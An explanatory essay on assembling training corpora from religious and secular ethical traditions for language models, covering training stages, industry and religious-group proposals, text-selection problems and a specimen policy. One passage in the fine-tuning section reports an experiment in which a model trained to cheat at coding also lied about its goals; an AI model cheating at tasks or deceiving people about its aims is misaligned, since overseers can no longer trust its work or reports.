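# Building training corpora from many ethical and religious traditions, and the problem of selective borrowing

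## What is proposed, and how training text shapes a model

A cross-tradition corpus is a body of text that a curator assembles from several traditions to train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A tradition here means a community's texts, practices and ways of interpreting them, handed down over generations, and the term covers secular schools of thought as well as religions. Proponents hope that a model trained on the moral teaching of, say, Buddhists, Jews, Confucians and Christians will behave better than one trained on whatever is on the web. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values.

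A language model gets nearly everything it has from human writing. Religious and philosophical communities have long worked on how people become good, and have written much of it down, so it seems natural to give the model more of that writing or to choose it better. But a good part of any tradition isn't writing. A curator can put the text of a prayer into a training set, but not the act of praying. Curators also can't include every text, which raises the worry of selective borrowing. This means taking some passages or ideas from a tradition while leaving behind what they depend on there. How serious the problem is depends partly on what the text is supposed to do to the model, and therefore on when in training curators add it.

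### Where text enters a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which together predict what comes next in a piece of text. Software first splits the text into units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a vast body of text, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T is

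L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The lower the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, the more that token adds to the loss. If the model gives "neighbour" a probability of 0.5 after "love thy", the token adds about 0.69; at 0.9, it adds about 0.11. The loss depends only on these probabilities, not on whether a sentence is true, admirable or meant as a warning. The model lowers its loss on the Sermon on the Mount and on the slaughter at Jericho in the same way, by giving higher probability to the tokens that come next. So pretraining can plausibly supply knowledge of a tradition's texts, familiarity with its vocabulary, and a range of voices that later training can draw on. It is much less clear that pretraining supplies a preference for one voice over another.

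A curator who adds scripture at this stage is adding to scripture already in the training data. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), a study of religious texts in language technology, describes an audit of MADLAD-400, a web dataset of 3 trillion tokens. The auditors checked a preliminary version in 498 languages. They found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages and of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37, but reported no significant amount of the Qur'an in any.

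*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a larger effort of the same kind, with 20 terabytes of non-English text from 96 snapshots of the web, covering 1,868 pairs of language and script. In 1,320 of those pairs, about 70 percent, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. This does not show that the Bible dominates training data, because the figure combines scripture with an encyclopedia and counts every pair equally, though about a third hold no more than 100 documents each. The figure is also somewhat circular, because the software that recognizes rare languages often learned them from Bible translations and is likely to find more of the same. Still, in many small languages, a model may have little to learn from besides these sources.

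In English the difficulty is the opposite. Suppose a curator collects 30 million tokens, roughly thirty times the length of the Bible. That would be one token in 100,000 in a pretraining set of 3 trillion. The curator can repeat the text to raise its sampling weight, which is the share of training tokens that comes from one part of the corpus (unrelated to the weights inside the model). Each full pass over the text is an epoch, and reaching even 1 percent would take about a thousand epochs. FineWeb2 also repeats the documents judged best, but stops at ten.

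The practical way around this is continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on next-token prediction using a chosen corpus. That corpus can make up most of the training data in this stage. Continued pretraining can change the model's style, its vocabulary and its associations with a topic. It can also weaken abilities that the chosen text does not exercise.

Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with the answers the developer wants, to change how the model behaves. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, which puts the work within reach of a seminary or a hobbyist. A small corpus has the best chance of changing conduct at this stage, because the examples show conduct directly. The change may also spread further than intended. *The Coming Flood* (Kadous,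 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to cheat at coding problems and it also lied about its goals, an effect called emergent misalignment. Perhaps training in a narrow virtue would generalize too, but that is an inference from the experiment, not a finding, and few passages of scripture illustrate a virtue as clearly as a faked coding solution illustrates cheating.

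Text can also enter as a constitution, a written set of principles that a company uses in training. According to Kadous, who attended one of Anthropic's meetings with religious leaders, the company puts Claude into hypothetical scenarios, another system (usually an older version of Claude) scores the responses against the document, and training reinforces the good ones and suppresses the bad. This is called reinforcement learning with AI feedback. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a related use, in which Claude learns to critique and revise its own answers against the principles. Either way, a sentence in the constitution has far more influence than a verse in the pretraining data, which is just more text to predict, because it can serve as the standard for a great many answers. But a word like "compassion" appears in the constitution without its commentaries,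 so the scoring model has to interpret it using whatever it learned in pretraining.

The prompt, the text a model receives when it is used, comes last. It does not change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. A prompt can draw on what the model learned in pretraining, but it can supply a tradition the model never learned only to the extent that the material fits in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.

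### Who wants what

Anthropic has been the most public about talking to religious communities. In *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, Fauria (2026) reports for the Associated Press that co-founder Christopher Olah gave the reason at the Vatican in May 2026, saying, "These are not questions a lab can answer." Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), published that same month, describes several months of dialogues with clergy, scholars, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it does not aim to align Claude with a single tradition's worldview and wants it to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints. It sought accumulated thinking about how good character forms, and it hopes the conversations will inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains into the model and the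 behaviors it chooses to test. One session has already led to an experiment with a tool that reminds Claude of its commitments during a task.

According to Scientific American, about 15 religious thinkers attended the meetings in late March, and a gathering in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended in March, recalled that participants were unsure what to do with the information they received. Kadous criticized the constitution itself, which struck him as a synthesis of three strands of Western philosophy, centered on the individual. He found nothing in it of the African idea of ubuntu or of the Muslim's membership in an ummah, the community of believers. Adding texts to the training corpus would not fix this by itself, because the gap he describes is in the document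 used to grade the model's answers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a different aim. He said in 2025 that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", a remark that Fauria sets against the objections of the anthropologist Webb Keane and the legal scholar Paolo Carozza. The "or whatever" suggests that the phrase should not be read too strictly. Still, duties are harder to average than survey answers, which can be converted into numbers. For example, a Hindu may hold that slaughtering cattle is gravely wrong, while a Muslim may sacrifice a cow at Eid as an act of worship. The midpoint between their views would be mild disapproval, which neither of them holds.

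The most concrete offer of text comes from 84000, a nonprofit that is translating the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English. The canon has two parts, the Kangyur (the words attributed to the Buddha, 70,000 pages) and the Tengyur (treatises and commentaries, 161,800 pages). In Khyentse Foundation's *Translating the Words of the Buddha*, 84000's executive director, Huang Jing Rui, writes that more than 80 percent of the Kangyur has been translated and more than half published, while work on the Tengyur has only begun. She adds that 84000 is working with alignment researchers to explore how the translations and its network of teachers and scholar-practitioners can contribute to the ethical alignment of AI. The idea was discussed publicly at a San Francisco workshop in July 2025. 84000's *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics* quotes Max Song, an AI researcher and 84000 fellow, calling the translations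 a "unique corpus of data" that could help guide the development of superintelligence.

Pretraining a model on 84000's texts is in tension with 84000's own view of them. Its concept paper on the use of AI in translation holds that Buddhists never considered the written text sufficient in itself. Transmission meant hearing a human authority explain the text and then taking the teaching in through practice, and a model in pretraining gets neither. Huang's mention of teachers suggests that 84000 sees the difficulty, though her article does not say what the teachers would do. Other custodians of Buddhist texts reject any involvement with AI. The Digital Orientalist's *AI Ethics and the Humanities* (2025) recounts that a widely shared post at SuttaCentral, an Australian project for early Buddhist texts, called for keeping the site free of AI forever.

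Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, makes the broadest claim for religion. In *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, he argues that religious commitment restrains bad behavior better than secular ethics does, and that AI laboratories should apply this lesson to their models. He suggests that engineers might build in a version of the Christian doctrine of original sin, so that a model distrusts its own seemingly good intentions, or use Hindu dharma to bind it to its rightful duties and so curb any drive for power. His evidence is that religious commitment does better on charitable giving, volunteering, recidivism and recovery from addiction, and that professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues.

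All of this evidence concerns people. A believer who gives to charity usually has a congregation, a calendar of obligations and somebody who would notice a lapse, while a model trained on a doctrine has none of these. The point about ethicists also weakens the case for his own remedy, because if years of reading moral philosophy do not improve a philosopher, it is not obvious why reading theology should improve a model. His use of original sin is a small case of selective borrowing, since he takes the suspicion of human motives and leaves out the redemption that Christians attach to it.

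Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, works from one tradition and gives a more careful argument for doing so in an interview, *Tim Hwang on The Pope's Encyclical, Aquinas on AI Cognition, VirtueBench* (2026). He argues that alignment is applied moral philosophy presented as science, because somebody inside each company has to decide what the model should do. Anyone may therefore attempt it from their own first principles, including Christian ones, and tests can show whose methods work better. He also conjectures that Christianity is the moral tradition most strongly represented in training text, in which case Christian language could steer models in ways that secular language cannot.

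One of Hwang's interviewers objected that Enlightenment liberalism seemed much better represented. Hwang was willing to leave the ranking open, since his method only requires the Christian material to be present. Drexel reports Hwang's estimate that the leading models contain about 15 English-language Wikipedias' worth of Christian thought, two or three orders of magnitude more than everything written on AI alignment research. Drexel doesn't show how the figure was calculated, and volume alone would not show how much of a model's conduct the text shapes. Hwang would also like every other religious group to run its own alignment research and fine-tune its own models, in what he calls a free-for-all.

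Hwang's argument and 84000's lead to opposite conclusions about training, and the case for adding text is strongest for traditions that have little of it in the data. Hwang can rely on prompting because the training data already contains plenty of Christian text. When 84000 began, less than 5 percent of the Tibetan canon was available in any modern language, so a model could hardly have learned much of it.

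### Consulting a tradition and training on its texts

Asking religious scholars for advice is different from training a model on their scriptures, though people who hear of the first can easily assume the second. Every large laboratory does train on scripture in a weak sense, because the web contains it. But a curator needs to know whether anyone has trained a model on an anthology chosen from the traditions for its moral content.

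Anthropic has publicly reported consultations and said they might affect its constitution, the values it trains and its evaluations. It has not announced an anthology. Altman's remark was about what ChatGPT should reflect, and he gave no method. 84000 is exploring the idea, and Drexel wrote an opinion essay. Hwang's institute has gone furthest in public testing. In Hwang's account of its best-known result, the psalms went into the context window, so the model's weights did not change. Drexel describes this as feeding a model scripture, which sounds like training. A method called reinforcement learning through Christian feedback also comes up in the interview. That would be training, though the name suggests it uses Christian judgments of a model's answers rather than Christian texts.

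Outside this group, the faith-technology company Gloo has built a Christian-aligned model called Kallm on top of the Chinese model DeepSeek, Quartz reports. A developer could make such a model by training on scripture, training on graded answers, or adding a standing prompt, so one cannot tell from the label which texts were used. The Buddhist Digital Resource Center (BDRC) plans to release open Buddhist datasets into the main repositories from which commercial AI developers take their training data, but the developers will decide what to do with them.

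No laboratory is known to have said that its training data includes a dedicated anthology of this kind. One may still exist, because the leading companies do not publish full inventories of what they train on. The consultations are also only partly open. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes dozens of scholars signing nondisclosure agreements and a company insisting that key parts of many conversations stay confidential.

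### Four purposes

A curator has to decide what the corpus is for before choosing any texts, and the proposals above tend to mix several purposes. One is to teach the model about traditions, so that it can report accurately what Sikhs or Stoics teach. Another is to make the model itself behave well, whether or not it can cite anyone. A third is to represent users fairly, so that believers and unbelievers both find their views described as they hold them, which is probably closest to what Altman wants. The fourth is to establish a shared moral minimum, a short set of rules that people from every tradition could accept.

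A text can be useful for teaching a model about a tradition without being one the model should imitate. To teach a model the full disagreement over lending at interest, a curator would include Deuteronomy 23, which forbids Israelites to charge one another interest but lets them charge foreigners; the Qur'an's ban on riba in its second chapter; the medieval Christian prohibition and Calvin's loosening of it; and the legal commentaries that explain what counted as interest. Much of this is dry, and few people would want a chatbot to follow the rule about foreigners.

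A model needs almost none of this material to behave well. When it advises a borrower, it should explain the terms plainly and not press a bad loan on someone desperate. It might learn this from stories like the parable in Matthew 18, in which a master forgives his servant an enormous debt and the servant then has a fellow servant jailed over a small one. A few hundred sample conversations in which an adviser behaves decently might work better, and they need not mention religion.

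If the aim is to represent users fairly, the curator would want recent rulings, surveys and people's own accounts, because old texts don't record what Muslims, Jews and Christians now do about mortgages. Some Muslims refuse conventional loans and use Islamic finance contracts. Others take an ordinary mortgage, relying on a legal opinion that allows it in cases of need, and others never ask whether it is allowed.

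A shared minimum has to drop the ban altogether, since most Christians no longer hold to it. That leaves something like "do not exploit a person in need". Members of all three religions could accept that, but it omits the rule that many Muslims consider the substance of the teaching.

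## Choosing the traditions and the texts

Once the purpose is settled, a curator needs a list of traditions, and the first draft is likely to read "Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism, Judaism". Scholars of religion have argued since the 1960s that this list is a largely European and fairly recent classification rather than a plain inventory of what exists.

### What counts as one tradition

In *The Meaning and End of Religion* (1962), the Canadian historian of religion Wilfred Cantwell Smith argued that the Latin word *religio* meant something close to reverence or piety, and that Europeans began to speak regularly of "a religion" only in the early modern period. By then the phrase meant a named, bounded system of beliefs, one among others of its kind. Many of the names, including Confucianism, entered general use in the nineteenth century. Smith thought Islam was a partial exception,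 because the Qur'an itself supplies the name. He proposed replacing the noun with two terms, "cumulative tradition" for the scriptures, temples, laws and customs that a historian can observe, and "faith" for what belongs to a person. On his terms, a corpus could contain part of the cumulative tradition but not faith.

Jonathan Z. Smith of the University of Chicago made the point more sharply in 1982, in a passage that Fauria quotes: Western man "has had only the last few centuries in which to imagine religion". He thought scholars could keep comparing religions, but that they create the category for their own purposes. They should therefore be able to explain why they drew its boundaries where they did, which is a modest demand that a curator can also meet.

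Tomoko Masuzawa's *The Invention of World Religions* (2005) traces how the list of "world religions" was formed. For centuries European writers sorted humanity into Christians, Jews, Muslims and everybody else, whom they called heathens or idolaters. Nineteenth-century scholars divided the last group into separate religions, mainly by studying languages and manuscripts, and by the early twentieth century a list of about ten had become standard. Masuzawa argues that this list sounded pluralist but still judged other religions by the standard of Christian Europe. Theories of language and race also affected the sorting, so scholars could admire Buddhism as an "Aryan" religion open to all mankind while treating Islam as a narrowly "Semitic" one. She told Fauria that the people who practiced Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived.

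One can accept all of this and still find the names useful. Hundreds of millions of people now call themselves Hindus, and governments count them and pass laws about them. A category that began in European scholarship can become real in the lives of people who adopt it, as nations do. Masuzawa herself says it is "as if the whole world has kind of bought into it". Her critique applies more strongly when a curator uses the names to sort old texts. A curator who files the Upanishads under Hinduism assigns them to a community that took its present shape long after they were composed.

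The five names also refer to different kinds of things. Judaism is a people as well as a religion, and one can belong to it without holding any particular belief. Hinduism is closer to a family of religions. Andrew Wilson, who edited the International Religious Foundation's anthology of sacred texts, *World Scripture* (1991), notes in his essay *World Scripture and Education for Peace* (1991) that monists, dualists and worshippers of a single God all quote the same Vedas and Upanishads. Christians disagree about which books belong in the Bible. Protestant editions usually have 66 books and Catholic ones 73, while the Ethiopian Orthodox canon has 81 by the usual count. The list also leaves out the 310 million people whom *Modeling the Sacred* puts under "traditional Chinese religion", about 21 times the number of Jews.

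Curators who agree that religions have blurred boundaries may still disagree about where to divide them. *Modeling the Sacred* compares religions to languages, which vary by region and absorb local practices, and warns against treating them as discrete. Wilson, in *World Scripture*, agrees but looks for an underlying unity, since a Catholic mystic and a Zen monk may have more in common with each other than with fundamentalists in their own religions. Someone else could take the same observation as a reason to split Hinduism into a dozen traditions.

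It is safer to divide a corpus into too many traditions than too few, because labels are easy to merge later. A curator who has filed Theravada monastic rules and Zen sayings together as "Buddhism" will have to go back through the texts to separate them. A workable rule is to treat texts as belonging to one tradition when their readers accept largely the same commentaries and the same teachers' right to correct a reading. Theravada Buddhism in Sri Lanka roughly meets that test, but Buddhism as a whole does not. This rule produces many traditions (*Modeling the Sacred* mentions disputed estimates of several thousand religions), so the curator must leave most of them out, and splitting a tradition may change its share of the training tokens. But users can better tell what a corpus contains when it is labeled "Shafi'i law and Lutheran catechisms" rather than "Islam and Christianity."

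Some traditions have no written scripture. *World Scripture* includes African, Native American and Pacific traditions on the ground that scripture matters because it is inspired and authoritative, not because it is written. This rule is sensible, but someone still has to write oral material down before an anthology can include it. For example, an Akan prayer in the collection, which drummers in Ghana perform on talking drums, comes from a scholar's 1963 book on Akan drumming. The editor could print only a translation of a transcription, without the drums or the occasion.

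Secular ethics has plenty of books but no institution that could declare a canon. A curator can borrow a philosophy department's reading list and get Aristotle, Kant and Mill, but most people who live without religion learned their morals from parents, schools, novels, the law and the customs of their trade. A curator who wants to represent them needs some of those sources too. The line between secular and religious is also uncertain. Many anthologists file Confucius under religion, while many of his admirers describe his teaching as ethics. Wilson observes that utilitarianism, hedonism and materialism do not appear among the positions in the world's scriptures, and treats this as evidence that religions converge. But those positions were unlikely to appear in a collection limited to scripture, so their absence is weak evidence.

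### Rules for choosing texts

Canonical status, meaning that a community treats a text as authoritative, is the easiest selection criterion to defend because the community has already done the choosing. *World Scripture* accepts each religion's own definition of its canon wherever there is one. But canons differ greatly in size: Muslims have one Qur'an, while Hindus, Jains and Mahayana Buddhists have open canons that can run to hundreds of books from many periods. Believers also do not always consult the canon. An observant Jew who wants to know whether something is allowed on the Sabbath will look in a legal code or ask a rabbi, and will probably not start with Exodus.

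A curator who selects for influence can include those later works, such as legal codes, prayer books, catechisms, and *The Imitation of Christ*. But influence is hard to measure, and the obvious measures (print runs, citations, university syllabuses) favor literate majorities. Influence is also no sign of merit, since the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century manual for prosecuting witches, went through many editions.

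A project about conduct might naturally select texts for their moral content. C. S. Lewis's list of moral sayings and the virtue survey by Dahlsgaard, Peterson and Seligman show how compact the result can be. But the anthropologist Webb Keane told Fauria that the idea of religion as a rule book comes from scriptural religion, by which he mostly means the Abrahamic faiths. A curator who looks for extractable principles will therefore favor traditions that state them and distort those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

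Such a curator will also discard passages whose point only becomes clear later. The Chandogya Upanishad opens by telling the reader to meditate on the syllable Om, which no search for moral teaching would pick out. The Oxford philologist Friedrich Max Müller explains in his *Preface to the Sacred Books of the East* (1879) that the text goes on to identify Om with one larger thing after another, from the Veda to breath to the spirit in the sun, until the pupil learns that salvation comes from knowledge of the highest Self rather than from sacrifices.

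Selecting for agreement means keeping a passage if other traditions have something like it, as Aldous Huxley did in *The Perennial Philosophy*. This rule suits a corpus meant to represent a shared moral minimum. For any other purpose, its drawback is that it removes whatever is unique to a tradition. The corpus also cannot be used as evidence that traditions agree, because the curator removed the disagreements.

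Curators choose texts for their availability in English more than they like to admit. This has an advantage, since a curator who can read a translation can check it. But it favors whatever earlier translators wanted to translate, and the more a text is used, the more convenient it becomes to use again. *Modeling the Sacred* searched the archive of the main professional association for computational linguistics and got between 1,920 and 3,890 results for "bible", depending on the run, against 291 to 547 for "quran", 7 for "tripitaka" (the Buddhist canon) and 6 for "upanishads". Papers in the archive mostly describe the Bible by its availability, convenience, size and number of languages, and seldom mention that it is a religious text. Wilson's team took more trouble over *World Scripture*, looking for translators who practiced the religion and wrote good English, and commissioning new translations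 when they found nothing adequate.

Most communities that teach have worked out what a student should read first. The Confucian scholar Zhu Xi, for example, wanted students to read the *Great Learning* first, then the *Analects* and the *Mencius*, and the *Doctrine of the Mean* last. A curator who follows such an order gets the introductions and commentaries that make the hard texts intelligible. But a syllabus belongs to a particular school, and for most of history it was written for men training to be clergy or officials. Developers also usually shuffle their training data, which destroys the order unless someone deliberately preserves it.

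Finally, a curator can ask adherents to choose the texts. They know the material, and other members are more likely to accept the result. But professors and officeholders are easier for an outsider to find than devout members with ordinary jobs, so the curator may ask too few of the latter. The adherents may also have little power if someone else has already fixed the headings under which they supply passages.

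### Complete books and their gaps

Müller's *Sacred Books of the East*, fifty volumes of English translation published between 1879 and 1910, shows how relying on canon limits what a curator can include. The program printed in its first volume admits only "great and original" religions that claim sacred books as their foundation and have preserved them in manuscript. Apart from Judaism and Christianity, Müller found six: the religions of the Brahmans and of the followers of Buddha, Zarathustra, Confucius, Laozi and Muhammad. He left out the Greeks because he regarded Homer as national epic, the Celts and Slavs because their oral traditions had mostly perished, and the Egyptians and Babylonians because their texts were still too difficult for anyone but specialists to use. His rule also excludes the religion of any living people without books.

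Encyclopaedia Iranica's entry on the *Sacred Books of the East* counts 21 volumes of Vedic and Brahmanic texts, 10 for Buddhism, 8 for Zoroastrianism, 4 for Confucianism, 2 each for Taoism, Islam and Jainism (a late addition), and 1 for the index. The entry attributes this distribution partly to the size of the different literatures, but more to Müller's interests and the influence of imperial Britain, since all but the six Chinese volumes concern religions that began in India or still had followers there. Molendijk's *Friedrich Max Müller and the Sacred Books of the East* records that the India Office, the British government department responsible for India, helped pay for the series. Both Islamic volumes are the Qur'an, so the series includes no collection of hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and no book of Islamic law.

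Müller distrusted anthologies because, he argues in the preface, nobody who publishes extracts has ever resisted the temptation to include what is beautiful or startling and leave out what is tedious, repulsive or hard to construe. As a result, readers had come to expect pure wisdom from the Vedas and the Buddhist canon. He thought the bad passages were there because people in an age without literature treated any saying handed down from their ancestors as sacred, so a triviality or a forgotten battle song could survive alongside real insight. If so, canonical status shows that a community preserved and revered a text, but it is little evidence that each sentence in it is wise.

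He declared that he and his translators had "suppressed nothing" except some passages about sex that would sound coarse in modern English. He left these untranslated and gave the original in a note when necessary. The first year's volumes also left out material. They included James Legge's translation of the Confucian *Book of Odes*, but only "the religious portions", according to the title. Legge had decided which of the ancient songs counted as religious, the kind of sorting that Masuzawa describes.

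Müller also excludes the Jewish and Christian scriptures from the series, in half a sentence of his program and without giving a reason. Encyclopaedia Iranica notes that these texts were already easy to obtain for comparative study, which may be explanation enough. The Bible still influenced the series. According to *Forgotten Bibles* (2016), the edition "textualized and religionized" the East and promoted the idea that Eastern religious texts work as scriptures in the way the Bible does. A curator who asks for "the scripture" of each tradition makes the same assumption.

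### An anthology built for harmony

*World Scripture* is the kind of book Müller warned against, but it is also the most tempting precedent for an AI corpus because its passages are already sorted by topic. It contains more than 4,000 passages from 268 sacred texts and 55 oral traditions, arranged under 164 themes. Wilson restricted it to scripture wherever he could, which excluded the writings of mystics, saints and sages. He also left out dead religions, such as those of ancient Egypt, because he wanted the book to promote harmony among living ones.

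The sponsor of *World Scripture* had its own theology. Sun Myung Moon, founder of the Unification Church, conceived the book and commissioned it in 1985, and the president of the International Religious Foundation provided what *World Scripture* calls "unstinting financial support". Pokorny (2018), in *Unification Movement*, describes the wider movement as a cluster of organizations, businesses and campaigns around a millenarian church formally founded in Seoul in 1954. Wilson writes that the book promotes what Moon called "Godism", an effort to establish universal religious values as the basis of public life. He also took it as an axiom that Allah, Brahman, Nirvana and the spirits all denote one Ultimate Reality, to which a Theravada Buddhist would have good reason to object.

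More than forty scholars and religious leaders helped. The list that Wilson prints includes the Grand Mufti of Syria, the high priest of the Parsis and a monsignor from the Vatican's doctrinal office, but it also shows how uneven such a panel can be. It identifies advisers on Christianity as Orthodox, Catholic or Protestant, but puts all four advisers on Islam under "Islam", with no mention of Sunni or Shia. One of the two advisers on African traditional religions headed a department of comparative education in Warsaw, and the adviser on Japanese religions was an Anglican canon who had served at Kobe Cathedral.

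The headings mattered more than the panel. They follow the order of Christian systematic theology, from God and creation through sin and salvation to the last things. *World Scripture* acknowledges this, says that a Buddhist scheme built on the Four Noble Truths would have been possible, and invites those who object to compile their own. Smart, the scholar of religion who wrote the foreword, also notes the editor's "broadly theistic angle". Acknowledging the angle does not remove its effect. There is no topic called "resurrection", because Wilson preferred topics broad enough for several religions. He put Muslim and Christian passages on the raising of the dead under headings such as "The Immortal Soul", next to Buddhist passages on rebirth. Most Buddhist schools deny the existence of an immortal soul, so a model that learned the passages together with their headings would learn a mistake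 about Buddhism from accurate quotations.

Wilson's contributors also avoided passages that attack other religions. *World Scripture* gives as examples the New Testament's polemics against the Jews, the Lotus Sutra's against Theravada Buddhism as an inferior vehicle, and the Qur'an's against the doctrine that Jesus is the Son of God. But the belief that God has no son is close to the center of what Muslims believe about God, so leaving out the Qur'an's passages as polemic also leaves out doctrine.

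The way Wilson selected topics and passages affects what the book can prove. He writes that the religions concur on about 80 percent of the topics, and takes this as evidence for one God. He argues that his axiom didn't produce this result, because the agreement extends well beyond statements about God to conduct and the afterlife. But he had chosen topics that many religions shared, dropped some that only one or two had, and played down passages in which scriptures contradict each other. The introduction makes a weaker claim than the essay, that each religion has "something to say" about more than 70 percent of the topics. Religions can discuss the same topic without agreeing on it, as Jews and Christians do with the Messiah.

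*World Scripture* tells readers not to take it as one universal teaching and warns that passages taken out of their usual context are easy to misread. A human reader can heed that warning, but a model's training data might omit it or include it only once among 4,000 quotations. The sponsor's share grew in the sequel, *World Scripture and the Teachings of Sun Myung Moon*, where the movement's own texts account for 38.5 percent of the citations, more than Judaism and Christianity combined.

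### Following a tradition's own course of study

The most recent of the three collections, IslamicTurathBench, is a test of 3,465 questions in Arabic on *turāth*, the classical heritage of Islamic scholarship. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) present it in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*. The questions come from 35 books, which the team suggests developers could also use for pretraining or fine-tuning.

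Three professors of Islamic studies picked the books. They took their seven fields from classical Muslim classifications of knowledge, including Ibn Khaldun's. The fields are Qur'an sciences, hadith sciences, theology, law, legal theory, Sufism and the life of the Prophet. Within each field they followed *tadarruj*, the principle that a student should acquire knowledge in stages. Beginners get introductory manuals, mostly by modern authors in accessible Arabic. Intermediate students get standard treatises and annotated textbooks, and advanced students get multi-volume commentaries and the primary authorities.

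This reverses the order that *World Scripture* assumes, in which scripture is the source and comes first. It also presents Islam very differently from Müller, whose two Islamic volumes contain only the Qur'an. None of the 35 works is the Qur'an by itself, and the questions draw on scripture through people who explain it, such as the thirteenth-century commentator al-Baydawi. For a model that will answer questions from Muslims, works that explain scripture are probably more useful than the Qur'an alone, since most Muslims also depend on scholars to tell them what a verse requires, though one would want the Qur'an as well.

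The stages seem to track difficulty. Gaben and colleagues tested ten AI systems between December 2025 and March 2026, and the average score fell from 0.82 on beginner questions to 0.73 on intermediate and 0.67 on advanced ones, where 1 is perfect. The advanced questions are also designed to require harder reasoning, so the books alone may not explain the drop. Systems averaged 0.84 when given the relevant passage and 0.57 on open questions without it. A curator might conclude that extra text from the advanced works would add most. It is equally possible that supplying the passage when the question is asked would work better.

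Even here, the selection represents only part of "the Islamic scholarly tradition." All six books of law are by jurists of the Shafi'i school, one of the four Sunni schools, and none of the 35 works is Shia. Gaben and colleagues say they do not claim to cover every school of law. They also preferred digitized texts, and all but two of the books have machine-readable versions, so convenience affected the choice in Arabic as it does in English. Where recognized scholars differ, a question specifies which school, author or book the answer should follow, and 32 of the open questions accept any of several answers. This way of handling disagreement is worth copying, and a training corpus could carry the same labels.

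### Passages on war, slavery and women

Any rule a curator uses will let in some terrible passages. Deuteronomy 20 tells Israelite armies to kill everything that breathes in the cities of certain peoples. Leviticus 25 allows Israelites to buy slaves from the surrounding nations and bequeath them to their children. The Laws of Manu say that a woman must never be independent. Most classical commentators read Qur'an 4:34 as allowing a husband, after other steps, to strike a disobedient wife. Using only secular authors does not help much. Aristotle, for example, argued that some people are slaves by nature.

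The simplest way to handle passages that permit slavery, such as the one in Leviticus 25, is to omit them. Training may repeat a small corpus for many epochs, and each one makes the model more likely to reproduce the passage. That is reason enough to leave it out of a corpus of examples of how to behave. Omission works badly in a corpus meant to teach a model about traditions. The model has very likely read the passage already, because the Bible is all over the web, so omitting it mostly deprives the model of the discussion a curator could have included with it. Omission would also leave the model poorly prepared to explain history. American slaveholders and abolitionists both argued from the Bible, and one cannot follow their argument without the verses the slaveholders used.

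Müller would have kept everything as it stood. Writing about the ancient religions, he said we want to know "not their wisdom only, but their folly also". That approach suits historians, who know roughly when a law was written and whether anybody still enforces it, but a model can't learn either fact from the text alone.

There is a good case for keeping such passages with commentary, although commentary can also mislead. Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish jurist, required an offer of peace before any war, even against the peoples Deuteronomy condemns, and held that those peoples no longer exist, so the verse stays in the Torah but nobody can act on it. Muslims still disagree about Qur'an 4:34. Many classical jurists restricted the husband's permission to strike his wife without abolishing it, while Laleh Bakhtiar (2007) translated the verb as "go away from them". Including only Bakhtiar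 would make Islamic law look gentler than most jurists have taught it, and including only the jurists would hide the disagreement.

### A specimen selection policy

The policy below is for a corpus that a developer would use in continued pretraining to teach a model about several traditions.

1. Purpose. The corpus teaches what members of each tradition hold and how they argue. It does not supply examples for the model to imitate.
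2. Traditions. Each entry names a community that shares commentaries and teachers, such as "Shafi'i jurisprudence". Broader labels like "Islam" go in a separate field. The curator publishes a list of the traditions considered and left out, with reasons.
3. Texts. The curator follows the tradition's own course of study from beginner to advanced. Where no written course exists, recognized teachers propose texts or recordings and name anything that outsiders should not use.
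4. Agreement. Resemblance to another tradition counts neither for nor against a text.
5. Cuts. The curator takes whole works or whole chapters, and marks every omission within them.
6. Gaps. If an important work is missing because no usable translation exists, the published list says so.
7. Review. At least two people trained in the tradition, from different institutions, check each selection. The sponsor does not choose them, and the curator publishes their objections.
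8. Passages on killing, slavery or the subordination of women. The curator keeps them when they occur in a chosen work. Each appears with the reading that authorities in the tradition have mostly applied, a dissenting reading from inside the tradition if there is one, and a dated note on present practice. If the curator cannot obtain any commentary, the passage stays out and its reference goes on the list of omissions.

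## Whether religions share a common core

A perennialist would object to the fourth rule of that policy, which gives a text no credit for resembling another tradition's texts. Perennialism is the view that the world's religions express one underlying truth. If it is correct, the passages on which religions agree probably come closest to that truth, and a curator who kept only those would lose little except details specific to each culture.

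People who say that religions share a common core may be making any of three claims. The first is that mystics in every tradition have essentially the same experience, even if they describe it differently afterwards. The second is that religions teach the same doctrine about ultimate reality and how humans relate to it, under different names and stories. The third is that religions ask people to behave in much the same way. Any of these could be true without the other two. Two monks might have identical experiences but disagree about whether they had met God, and a Confucian and a Methodist may both look after their aging parents without sharing a doctrine of God. The Golden Rule, found in many traditions, is evidence about ethics but not about what mystics experience.

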